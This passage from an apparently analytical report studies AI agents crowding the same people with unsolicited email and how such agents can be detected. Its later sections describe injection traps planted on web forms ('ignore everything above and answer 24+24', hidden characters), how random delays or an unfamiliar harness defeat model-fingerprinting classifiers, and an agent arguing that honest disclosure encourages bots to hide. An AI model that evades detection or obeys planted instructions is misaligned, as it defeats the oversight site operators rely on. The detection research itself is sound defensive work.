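*P* = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. If *β* is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. If *β* is 1 and the group is split 60 to 40, the agent joins the larger side about 60% of the time, which leaves the split roughly where it was. At 3.75, the value that the researchers used to model GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour, it joins the larger side 82% of the time, so a small lead soon grows into full agreement.

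For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew. Groups running Llama 3 70B could no longer agree in practice at about 30 agents, GPT-4o at about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo at about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group the researchers tried.

De Marzo described the set-up to PsyPost as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". This isolates majority-following, but an agent looking for a customer has thousands of options and never sees a full list of what other agents chose. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) also reports a follow-up in which models looked at simple pictures and were told a group's answer, which was wrong. The models were more likely to give the same answer if the group consisted of scientists or judges than if it consisted of children or chatbots.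 Agents may therefore be more likely to contact someone after learning that a respected academic recommends that person than after learning that other agents have written to them.

### Does a larger group agree more?

iLands has tens of thousands of agents, so it matters whether results from small groups hold for large ones. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words and earn points if they match. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. The researchers tested 11 pairs of words on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, always with a single model in each group. For large groups they measured how each model responds to every possible memory and simulated the rest.

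Small groups could settle on either word, but the larger the group, the more often the same word won. Above a certain size, it won every time the group reached agreement. That size was two agents for one model and pair of words, and around 10,000 for another.

A single agent's choices were a poor predictor of which word a group would settle on. Individual agents on all four models had nearly the same preference for "her" and "his", yet groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". For another pair of words, Llama groups of six or more agents settled on the one that a single Llama agent was less likely to choose. A company that tested one or five agents might therefore fail to predict which option thousands would choose.

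Larger groups became more predictable in the word game but found it harder to agree in De Marzo's experiment. The agents had different information. De Marzo's agents read a list of everyone's opinions, which influenced them less as it grew longer. An agent in the word game sees one partner at a time, however large the group, and earns points for matching. Agents that learn about each other through occasional posts also see little of the group at once, but they aren't rewarded for writing to the same person.

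### When agents gain by being different

If anything, an agent that emails strangers should avoid the people everyone else is writing to. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested agents in the Minority Game, which is based on the El Farol bar problem. In each round, 11 agents choose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win. They can see which side won in recent rounds. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model.

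A single Pro agent did slightly better than the weaker Flash-Lite agents. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Identical agents tend to choose the same side, and once there are enough of them, that side becomes the crowded one.

The researchers derived the share of strong agents at which the advantage should disappear:

*f*\* = 2*ε* / (2*ε* + 2*q* − 1).

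Here an ordinary agent chooses the more popular side with probability ½ + *ε*, and a strong agent correctly chooses the other side with probability *q*. If ordinary agents choose the more popular side 60% of the time and strong agents are right 80% of the time, *f*\* is 25%. This limit on the share of strong agents is higher when ordinary agents are more predictable and lower when the strong model is more reliable, because its copies then act more alike.

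In the pilot, the advantage disappeared at a share of about 13%, close to the 14% the formula predicted. The prediction had a margin of 7% to 25%, so the match isn't strong support for the formula. The reversal also occurred in a control where the strong agents shared a rule that didn't depend on the crowd, so acting alike may be enough to cause it, whether or not the agents try to outguess the others.

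One possible remedy is to let each agent decide partly at random. Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number to use in any way. This did not restore the strong model's advantage, and few choices followed the number, according to the logs. Chong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, who paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself in games that rewarded different answers. The copies gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

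Some markets break up this kind of agreement without any effort from the agents. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose on behalf of shippers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. The models' choices were extremely uniform on the first day, but whether they stayed that way depended on the market's rules, and an inbox has no such rules.

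### Traders that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025) of the US Federal Reserve found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that language models herd less than people. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, in which 32 financial professionals took turns trading an asset of uncertain value. Each trader got a private signal about the value and could see the earlier trades. Herding meant ignoring the signal and following the market.

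Four models replaced the professionals: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Averaged across the models, the agents traded on their private signals 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals did so 46% to 51% of the time. Information cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the agents' decisions and around 20% of the professionals'. When the agents disregarded their signals, they traded against the trend.

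The agents' explanations suggest that they went too far. They tended to overlook that earlier trades contain other people's information and are therefore sometimes worth following. After Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, the agents followed earlier trades when it was worthwhile, though still reluctantly.

Different models can't fully explain why this study conflicts with the other experiments, because both this study and De Marzo's tested Llama 3 70B. In De Marzo's study, the model clearly tended to follow the majority in groups of 50, yet it was one of the four models that were so independent on average here.

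A more likely explanation is what else the agents knew. The traders had a private signal with definite information about the asset. De Marzo's agents had only the list of other agents' opinions, so they had nothing to weigh against the majority. Cho's results fit this explanation well, since the agents often changed their answers when unsure and rarely when confident.

Prices in the trading experiment also discouraged copying, because earlier purchases had already made a popular asset more expensive. There is no such price increase when an agent copies a song recommendation or emails a philosopher whom 39 others have already emailed.

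The wording of the task mattered too. The results barely changed when Hansen and Lee used green for a signal that the asset was probably valuable and red for the opposite, but when they swapped the colours, the agents made very few rational decisions. A result from one prompt may therefore not hold with another.

An agent looking for a customer can learn from a philosopher's papers that he works on AI consciousness, but it can't tell whether he answers strangers. Its own research should therefore largely determine which field it contacts, while a visible reply could easily determine which person it chooses in that field. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but nobody has tested it.

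Hansen and Lee's traders sought profit, much as iLands agents aim to earn money, but the traders had guidance on how to decide. An agent told to earn $20 may never consider what other agents' contacts reveal.

### How to test whom agents contact

No experiment appears to have measured whom agents choose to contact when they can write to any stranger they find. The shopping studies don't involve searching for a person, and the studies that asked models to recommend scholars or estate agents collected names but didn't test whom the models would contact. Existing methods could test this directly without bothering anyone.

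The researchers would build a small synthetic web with 2,000 fictional people across 20 fields, each with a homepage, some published work and an email address that leads to the researchers' server. They would assign search rankings at random so that they could separate the effect of a person's ranking from the effect of their work. Each run would then release 1,000 agents, one after another. Each agent would have its own memory, the same instruction to earn $20 from a stranger, and no information about the other agents beyond what it could find on the web.

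Three things would vary:

- **Model mix.** All the agents run on one model, or they are split evenly among five from different companies.
- **Shared search.** Every agent gets the same ranking, or each gets its own random order of the relevant results.
- **Visibility.** Replies stay private, or some become public posts that the search engine indexes.

These make eight combinations. As in the music experiment, the researchers would run each combination in eight separate worlds, with the same people, pages and starting rankings. If the same person gets the most email in every world, a shared cause probably explains it. If the favourite differs from world to world, but only when replies are visible, the first few replies probably decided who became the favourite.

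A simple measure of convergence is how often two agents from the same world write to the same person. If all the agents chose at random, this would happen in one pair in 2,000. If they all chose from the same ranked list, with probability proportional to 1/rank, it would happen in about one in 41. The researchers should also report the largest number of emails that any one person received, since an average would not show it.

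The visibility condition could measure how many further contacts a public contact draws on average, which any estimate of feedback needs. The fictional people would answer one email in ten, and the researchers would publish a random half of those replies. They could then compare how many later emails went to people whose replies were published and to people whose replies stayed private. They would also have to check whether the published replies led agents to contact other people in the same field, as Shevlin's post may have led some to Sebo.

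The full design needs 64,000 agent runs, which would cost about $15,000 at 23 cents each, the average daily spending of an iLands agent in September. Hashemi and colleagues used more than twice as many agents, though each had a much shorter task.

Because no model learned about the fictional people in training, the test would miss whatever made an agent think of Rob Pike without searching for him. A second version could let agents browse the real web and write messages to real people, which the researchers' server would hold instead of delivering. The researchers would lose control over what the agents read, but they would find out which names come up when thousands of agents can write to anybody.

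## Measurements: the load on people and shared resources

The number of emails a person receives is a poor measure of the work they create. If Sebo spent two minutes on each of his 40 emails, they took 80 minutes that week, and a year at the same rate would take about 70 hours. With iLands' October population, he would get about 115 emails a week and need nearly four hours. Two minutes is a guess that allows time to read a short email and decide what to do with it, but not to answer it.

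The dozen or so emails that Futurism received in six weeks would have taken its newsroom about half an hour at two minutes each. Jason Koebler of 404 Media was still getting several a day in December. If "several" means five, they would take him more than an hour a week at the same rate. Journalists also get pitches from people, and without a count of those it is hard to say how much the agents add to the load.

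Sending an email costs much less than the recipient's time is worth. At the earlier guess of 200 tokens per email, an iLands agent spends about 20 cents, while two minutes of the recipient's time is worth $1 at $30 an hour. The $30 is also a guess, but those two minutes are worth more than the agent spends as long as the recipient's time is worth more than $6 an hour.

*Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a blog post about AI and scholarly publishing, compares this imbalance to a denial-of-service attack, which works when a request takes less effort to send than to handle. Its author helped design LOCKSS, a system for preserving digital documents that guards against such attacks by requiring more effort from whoever requests a service than from whoever provides it. Email has no such rule, and recipients usually have to read a message to find out whether it was worth their time.

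### When a backlog stops clearing

How much the extra work matters depends on how close the recipient already is to their limit. Suppose someone can handle ten items a day on average and deals with them in order. Items arrive at random, and most are quick but a few take very long (formally, handling times follow an exponential distribution). The average time from an item's arrival to its completion is then

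1 / (*μ* − *λ*) days,

where *μ* is the number of items the person can handle in a day and *λ* is the number that arrive.

With eight arrivals a day, an item takes half a day on average, and the person has about four items on hand at any time. With 9.5 arrivals, an item takes two days on average, and the person has about 19 on hand. The mail has increased by less than a fifth, but the average wait is four times as long. At ten a day or more, the person falls further and further behind. This happens even at exactly ten, when they could in principle keep up, because they can't save an idle hour for a busy day.

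Uneven arrivals lengthen the delay. If the eight items come in bunches of four, with two bunches a day on average, each item takes a day and a quarter instead of half a day. Agents with a shared cause tend to produce such bunches, so they can slow a recipient down without sending more mail in total.

The calculation applies only to people who have to deal with everything they get, such as an editor receiving submitted papers or a programmer receiving reports that their software is unsafe. Sebo, by contrast, can clear his email backlog by deleting messages unread.

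### Why a good message takes longer

Recipients can reject an obvious pitch from its subject line. If all 40 emails Sebo received had been obvious pitches that took ten seconds each, he would have spent less than seven minutes on them. If ten had been thoughtful questions about his research that deserved ten minutes each, those alone would have taken 100 minutes. The load on a person can therefore rise as agents get better at finding the right recipient, even if the number of emails stays the same.

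Some of that time may be well spent, since a good question can help a researcher. But the researcher doesn't choose when the questions come or how many there are.

The best evidence for this comes from software security, where anyone can report a flaw and the people responsible feel they must check every report.

### What happened to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed accounts of the security reports it receives. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is between 1.5 and 12 hours of human time per report. Only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to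 be genuine vulnerabilities, so the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each one it found. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

The table combines figures from Stenberg's blog and weekly emails with a January statement that appears in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026).

| Period | Security reports to curl | Result |
|---|---|---|
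| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% genuine vulnerabilities |
| One week in December 2025 | 9 | 1 confirmed vulnerability |
| 16 hours in January 2026 | 7 | some real bugs, no vulnerabilities |
| May 2026 | more than 1 a day on average | much higher quality than before |
| 24 hours in mid-May 2026 | 18 | mostly assessed four days later |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 confirmed by the end of the week |
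| 5 November 2026 | 45 findings in one email | 5 confirmed vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs |

Since 2019, curl's bug bounty had paid people more than $90,000 for finding 81 real vulnerabilities. Stenberg first tried other ways to discourage careless reports. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. The project stopped the bounty at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for poor reports.

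The number of reports then fell, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought it was too early to draw conclusions, partly because curl had moved its reports to a different website at the same time. That move didn't work out, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, the service it had used before, still without paying for reports (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

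According to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), by May curl was getting reports at four to five times the 2024 rate. Removing the reward hadn't reduced the number of reports for long. It may have improved their quality, but better AI tools are at least as likely an explanation, since Linux kernel developers noticed a similar improvement around the same time.

Better reports made the team's work harder. The team can close a false report once it has shown that the claim is wrong. For a real vulnerability, it also has to judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared, write a public advisory, and discuss all this with the person who found it. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on these reports, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

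When reports arrive faster than the team can handle them, the backlog grows, and Stenberg found it a mental strain to have a list of possible security flaws that was out of control. The 18 reports in mid-May were bunched together on a Swedish national holiday. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* noted that two years earlier, that many reports would have taken two months to arrive. At his earlier estimate of the time per report, they represented 27 to 216 hours of work.

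Longer reports take more time to review. The longest report of one week in December 2025 ran to 736 lines, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. In a guide for people who report flaws, Stenberg asks for a short first paragraph written by a human, partly to check that the sender understands the problem. He also asks for a script that triggers the flaw. If senders don't provide one, the work of writing it shifts from a nearly unlimited supply of senders to a few maintainers.

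In July 2026 curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) writes that the maintainers quickly felt relieved and went back to work they had neglected. He expected a rush when they reopened in August, since people might have saved up a month of findings. But curl received seven reports in the first week, close to the rate in May, and the following week was quiet. Most of the reports that curl would have received in July apparently never came. The senders may have lost interest, found another project, or never started looking. At other projects where Stenberg is on the security team, reports did not slow down much over the summer.

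The quiet didn't last, and the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report minor flaws in public so that more people can help with them. Stenberg says false AI reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, and the difficulty now is the large number of good ones. He doesn't expect the load to ease for several months.

The 45 findings in November came in one email from a scanner that Anthropic runs for important open-source projects. The curl project had asked to be included, and that email gave it more work than it used to get in months. Stenberg passed the findings on to his team over several days to soften the impact. Of the 45, 41 were real problems of some kind, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when he described the episode.

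The scanner is the closest thing to an autonomous agent in curl's accounts. Stenberg says AI played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl has received in recent months, which he can generally tell from their language and length. AI's involvement doesn't show whether a person chose curl and checked the findings or an agent did everything alone. Many reporters use pseudonyms and have never contacted the project before. Stenberg describes humans operating the tools, so most of this load probably comes from people using AI.

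### Different people, same bug

Security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have risen even more steeply. Willison (2026) reproduces figures from Willy Tarreau, a developer who follows the kernel's security mailing list. The list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week over the past year, and five to ten a day since the start of 2026. Most of the recent reports are correct, and the list needed more maintainers to handle them.

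Tarreau also noticed that the list had begun getting duplicate reports every day, in which two people had found the same bug with different tools, though perhaps only slightly different ones. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. In TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, blames the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

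If Torvalds is right about the tools, this looks a lot like convergence, with the tools as the shared cause, although he and Tarreau describe the senders as people using AI. A higher volume of reports would also produce more duplicates by itself. Three reports in a week make three pairs that could match, while 50 reports make 1,225, so matching pairs would be about 400 times as common even if any two reports were no more likely to match than before. Tarreau's observation fits a shared cause, but we would need a count of the duplicates to separate the effect of the tools from that of the volume.

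A duplicate report takes less time to handle than a new one, but somebody still has to recognise it. Torvalds complained that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that a fix had gone in weeks before. Fixes are public, so senders could avoid some of this by checking a recent version before reporting a bug, as the Linux kernel documentation asks.

### Papers and their reviewers

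Journals and conferences also invite submissions from anyone, and each submission takes up several people's time. *Flooded Zones Part 1* quotes an analysis of 19,000 papers and 70,000 reviews, nearly four per paper, from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. It also quotes Raphael Wimmer, a researcher in Germany who used an AI tool to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never done. If four reviewers each spent three hours (a guess) on such a paper, they would spend 12 hours in total, about 800 times as long as he took to produce it.

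The post also cites a study of the journal *Organization Science* by Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues. Submissions to the journal have risen by 42% since ChatGPT launched. The number with little or no AI writing fell, so the number with more AI writing rose by more than the total did. By February 2026 most submissions contained some AI writing.

These studies used Pangram, a commercial tool that estimates how much of a text a model wrote. It can't identify who decided to submit the paper. An author may have asked a model to polish their English, or an agent may have written the whole paper and sent it in. Some agents do look for places to submit their work, as Clips, the iLands agent, did when it tried to enter a philosophy competition, but there is no sign that agents send journals a noticeable share of their submissions.

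Pangram's analysis also classed 21% of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated. If that is right, some reviewers have had a model do their reviewing, so the number of submissions no longer indicates how many hours people spend reviewing them.

### One mailbox in New Mexico

Tow (2026), an engineer who runs his own mail server, reports in *Banker's Hours* that his mailbox received a median of seven spam messages a day for ten and a half months. In one week in mid-April 2026, the median jumped to about 290 on weekdays and stayed there until his records ended.

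Many obviously fraudulent messages can take less of their recipient's attention than a few relevant questions. The 290 messages a day were in a spam folder, and skimming their subject lines at one per second would take about five minutes, compared with nearly ten hours at two minutes per message. Sebo's six emails a day would have taken 12 minutes at the earlier estimate of two minutes each.

The log also shows that a few decisions can produce many senders. The messages after the jump came from 3,742 web domains, three-quarters of which were active for less than a day. Tow compared the hidden text, sending addresses and timing, and concluded that no more than a few dozen operations were behind them. Some messages still contained the instructions given to the model that wrote them, which were to keep the same offer but change the wording every time. The volume more than halved at weekends,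 so Tow infers that people with ordinary working weeks ran the campaigns. These messages were bulk mail reworded by a model, so they are poor evidence about agents that pick their own recipients.

The data also come from only one mailbox. The spam folder contained a little genuine mail, and Tow did not check every message by hand. He compared his figures with Microsoft's count of phishing emails, which fell from 2.9 billion to 2.6 billion a month between January and March 2026. Those months came before the jump in his own spam, so the comparison can't rule out a wider rise in April. Still, he thinks a few campaigns had found his address, and he does not treat his mailbox as evidence that spam was rising everywhere.

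### Websites and their visitors

A website can handle far more visitors than a person can answer emails, because a computer does the answering. Most of the AI traffic websites receive has also had little to do with agents. Training crawlers copy as many pages as they can to provide text for future models, whereas an agent fetches the few pages it needs for a task. In the year to July 2025, about 80% of AI crawling was for training, 18% was for search, and 2% was on behalf of a user, according to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites.

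That last group, crawling for users, includes agents. It increased more than 15-fold during 2025, according to Cloudflare's review of the year. This figure may be too low for agents, because an agent that works through an ordinary browser can look like a human visitor.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, where another visit costs almost nothing. Crawlers cost more to serve because they also read pages that hardly anyone else looks at, which Wikimedia has to send from its main data centres.

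Convergence therefore puts little extra load on a site like Wikipedia. If 40 agents read the same article, the last 39 add very little work for the servers, while 40 agents reading 40 obscure articles add a lot. Convergence is harder on people. One philosopher who gets 40 emails loses more than an hour, while 40 philosophers who get one each will hardly notice. Small websites fall somewhere in between, especially if they keep no stored copies or have to build each page afresh, as a search page does.

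### Do language models send people to fewer websites?

*Beyond Search*, a preliminary draft by Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), found no sign in the browsing of people in the United States that models send them to the same few websites. One might expect that pattern if models tend to suggest the same names.

The researchers first used Comscore's web-use records from 2019 to 2024 to compare 4,394 people who started using language models regularly between August 2023 and January 2024 with people who had not yet started. People visited more distinct websites each week after they started. The increase shrank over the next three months but did not disappear. The models may not have caused the increase, since people may start using a chatbot just when they have a complicated task that needs many sources.

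The Comscore result concerns how widely people browsed. To study where the models sent them, the researchers used a second panel of 308 Chrome users, whom they began recruiting in May 2025. They looked at the sites each person visited in the five minutes after a query and calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each site's share of the visits. The index is 1 if every visit goes to the same site and 0.2 if the visits are split equally among five.

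It averaged 0.639 after people asked a language model a question and 0.644 after the same people searched the web. People who did not use language models averaged 0.674 after a search. The first two figures are nearly the same, so the models at least did not make each person's browsing more concentrated.

However, the index measures how one person's visits are spread across sites, while convergence depends on whether different people visit the same sites. Suppose 1,000 people each visit five sites equally often. Each person's index is 0.2 whether they all visit the same five sites, which get 1,000 visitors each, or 5,000 different sites, which get one visitor each. A model could lead each person to visit more sites and still send everyone to the same ones.

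The people in the panel also chose which links to follow and when to stop, and their different jobs, tastes and habits would have helped to spread them out. Thousands of agents with the same model and the same instruction to earn $20 have far fewer differences to spread them out. Even agents that read several websites may each write to only one person, so they could still fill the same inbox.

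## Detecting convergence: who can see it and how

Detecting convergence means answering three questions, and nobody is well placed to answer all of them: whether each sender is an AI agent, whether the senders chose independently, and whether they are converging on the same person. Sebo, for example, could count the emails in his inbox, but he couldn't tell from the count whether 40 agents had each picked him or one person had set up all of them.

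| Who is looking | Is the sender an agent? | Are the senders independent? | Are they crowding one target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Only if the sender discloses it | Only from clues such as domains and timing | Yes, for their own inbox |
| Agent platform | Yes, for its own agents | Partly, from its logs and owners' accounts | Only for mail from its own agents |
| Mail provider | Sometimes, from the sending domain and server | Partly, from shared servers and domains | Yes, for its customers' inboxes, if it can recognise agents |
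| Model developer | Usually, from the tools the model is using | Partly, from customers' accounts | Only if it examines the drafts, and only for its own models |

In Jay's case, iLands could see one of the two emails being sent, and Organ could see the other. Jay's mail provider handled both, but it would have had to pick them out from his ordinary mail. If both agents ran on the same company's model, that company processed both drafts, though it may see a platform with thousands of agents as a single customer. If they ran on a downloadable model, its developer saw neither draft.

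### An alarm for crowding

Crowding is the easiest of the three to check, because it takes only a count. Suppose a person normally gets two messages a week from agents, which is about the average Futurism reported over six weeks. If messages arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the weekly number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of eight or more in a week is then

1 − *e*⁻² (2⁰/0! + 2¹/1! + … + 2⁷/7!) ≈ 0.0011,

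or about once in 900 weeks. An alarm that goes off at eight would give a false warning about once in 17 years. At Sebo's rate of nearly six emails a day, it would have gone off on the second day.

Real arrivals are burstier than this. Smith (2026) was getting about four emails a day from agents when four arrived within three hours. If emails arrived independently at that rate, four or more would fall in the same three-hour block about once every ten weeks. This burst is weak evidence by itself, since it may be the reason he posted, but a shared cause should produce bursts like it.

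The negative binomial distribution is a common model for bursty counts, because it allows the variance to exceed the mean. If the variance is three times the mean, a person who averages two messages a week will get eight or more about twice a year. To keep false alarms down to one in 900 weeks, they would have to raise the threshold to 17. Sebo's 40 emails would still exceed that threshold, but a smaller surge in messages might not.

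A news event raises the false-alarm rate even more. If an article about the person triples the expected number to six for a week, the chance of eight or more is about one in four, even if arrivals are independent. The inbox is crowded that week, so a recipient who wants relief may not consider the alarm false. But the alarm would mislead someone looking for a change in how agents choose people, because the article may have brought in more mail of every kind.

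Comparing the number of messages from agents with the number from human strangers would help explain the increase. If both triple, the article is probably the cause. If only the agents' messages triple, the agents may be responding to something that people ignore, such as a post by someone who replied to an agent.

Watching many people also produces more false alarms. A mail provider that checked 2,000 inboxes with a threshold of eight would get about two false alarms a week, even if every arrival were independent. It would need a higher threshold for each inbox, or a second check before it acted.

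### Is the sender an agent?

Most of the reported emails were easy to recognise because the agents disclosed what they were. If a message has no such disclosure, the recipient can ask whether the sender is an AI. The agent that emailed Schneier from its own server had a rule never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. But a reply confirms that the address works, and a less honest operator could leave the rule out.

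Some websites set traps instead. According to the second email that Schneier reprinted, the largest Lemmy server ends its application form with an instruction for bots to ignore everything above and answer 24+24. A careless agent writes 48 where a person would skip the line. Another server uses 59 invisible characters to hide an instruction to list "safety" as an interest. A philosopher could put a similar line on a contact page, such as a request that agents include a particular word in the subject. The agent that surveyed the forms expected these tricks to catch only naive models, which is probably right, although an honest agent might follow a visible request anyway.

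Websites can also watch how a visitor behaves. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where seven browsing agents and a group of people booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Browser details were of limited use because several agents shared the same ones. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from each other. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected one. An email contains none of these traces, so the method could help only if the agent visited the recipient's website first.

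As Kgomo recognised, knowing that an agent sent a message doesn't establish that it decided to. One way to investigate is to look at the timing of its posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Their software woke them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while one that a person keeps prompting will post less regularly.

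For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li took a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5 and 54.8% had a ratio above 1.

The main check on this method comes from a security breach that closed Moltbook for 44 hours, after which agents needed new credentials to return. Li reports in one place that the irregular, human-influenced agents came back first, but in another that the regular ones did, which makes the check less convincing. An agent that responds to events could also post irregularly without any human help. For email, only the platform could try the method, because a recipient who gets one message from an agent has no gaps between messages to measure.

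### One hidden operator or many independent ones?

The number of sending domains can overstate or understate the number of separate senders. Tow found signs of only a few dozen operations behind the 3,742 domains that sent spam to his mailbox. Many unconnected agents can also share one domain if they use the same platform or mail service. One of the emails to Schneier came through another provider's domain because, according to its delivery note, most mail providers would not accept mail from the agent's own server.

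Timing can be much stronger evidence. Four Moltbook accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in Li's main count, nearly all of them on 5 February 2026. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Li concluded that one operator ran all four with a script. But a platform that wakes many agents at once could produce a milder version of this pattern, so emails that arrive within minutes of each other don't prove that their senders share an operator.

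Similar wording is a less reliable sign that accounts share an operator. Comments from these four accounts were more varied than normal, with an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Li suggests that a single operator may have deliberately varied the prompts, but admits that the result could also point to several operators.

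Independent agents can sound coordinated because they run on the same or similar models. The iLands agent that wrote to Kgomo ended its email with "no is a complete answer". If another agent had used the same line, he might reasonably have suspected that one person was behind both, but both agents could have got it from the same model. A fair test would have the same model write similar emails for unrelated owners and measure how alike the emails are. Only similarity beyond that baseline would suggest a common operator.

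Reused text can still connect activity across websites. Axios reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by searching for the odd names agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused.

Payment details are probably the best clue a recipient can get. If two agents ask for money to be sent to the same digital wallet, the same party presumably controls both payments. This can be innocent if the party is a platform that collects money for all its agents. Different wallets are very weak evidence that the agents have different operators, because one operator can create a new wallet for each agent.

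Some of these clues are much stronger evidence than others. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that two emails have the same operator. If similar wording occurs in 90% of pairs with the same operator and 60% of pairs from independent agents on the same model, finding it raises the chance only to about 14%, so a recipient should give it little weight. If a shared private wallet occurs in 50% of pairs with the same operator and 0.1% of other pairs, finding one raises the chance to about 98%.

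### Why Moltbook's accounts were not independent agents

Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz, whose findings Li cites, found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, or about 88 agents per account. Moltbook didn't limit how quickly anyone could register agents, and one researcher created hundreds of thousands of accounts. The total therefore depended heavily on how many times people ran a registration script.

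Many of the registered agents may have done nothing. Li's two weeks of data include posts or comments from 55,932 agents, less than 4% of the claimed total. Even the 17,000 human accounts only roughly indicate how many separate decision-makers there are, because one person can have several accounts and many owners can copy the same instructions.

The same caution applies to iLands. If the company confirmed that 40 agents had written to Sebo, it would also need to report how many owners those agents had. iLands could count the owners from its account records, although an owner who used several email addresses might still look like several people.

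### Identifying a model from its clicks

Websites may also be able to tell which model is behind a visiting agent. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks that involved answering questions using Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. All the models used the same harness, the software that shows a model the screen and carries out its clicks.

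A script recorded every click, scroll and key press, and the time between them. The researchers summarised each session in 41 measurements, such as the average pause between clicks and the share of clicks on links. They trained a classifier to identify the model from these measurements, and tested it on sessions it had not seen.

The study's headline accuracy of up to 96% comes from one easily recognised model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The figure is an F1 score, which combines how many of a model's sessions the classifier found with how often it was right when it named that model. The average across all 14 models was 73% to 79%, depending on the set of tasks, against about 7% for random guessing. Timing was the most useful clue, since the models differed in how long they paused and how much their pauses varied.

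Random delays between actions made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy. Telling four models to follow a fixed browsing procedure reduced the average score from 92% to 44%, and retraining raised it to 96%.

Changing the harness was more disruptive. In a test with six models, a classifier trained on one harness scored between 10% and 21% on another, about the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses restored the score to between 74% and 81%. An operator can therefore hide a model by running it in a harness the classifier hasn't seen, but only until someone collects labelled examples of the model in that harness and retrains the classifier on them. Retraining for 14 models takes about three seconds.

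The method would rarely help a person whose inbox is filling up. An agent may need only a few clicks to find an email address on a personal website, but the classifier's average score was 27% after ten recorded events and reached 72% only after about 100. Recognising the model would also reveal a possible shared cause without identifying the operator, since 40 visits from one model could come from 40 operators. Lugoloobi and colleagues present the classifier mainly as a security risk, because a hostile website that recognises a model can choose an attack known to work on it.

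### Why an honest label may not help

These methods would matter less if agents reliably identified themselves. The first agent that wrote to Schneier said it already did so in the first line of everything it posted, and gained nothing from it. "Declared and undeclared draw the same 403", it complained, referring to the code a website returns when it refuses a request. It spent 20 hours trying to open accounts and earn money, but captchas, its server address's poor reputation and restrictions on new accounts stopped it before it reached an identity check. It argued that such a system encourages bots to hide.

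Slides about Google's reCAPTCHA presented at the IETF, which develops many internet standards, support part of this complaint. They describe agents as "guilty by association", because systems that fight abuse look for automation and agents are automated. But a captcha can't consider a disclosure in a post that the agent hasn't yet been able to publish. And websites can't admit everyone who claims to be an honest bot, because spammers would make the same claim.

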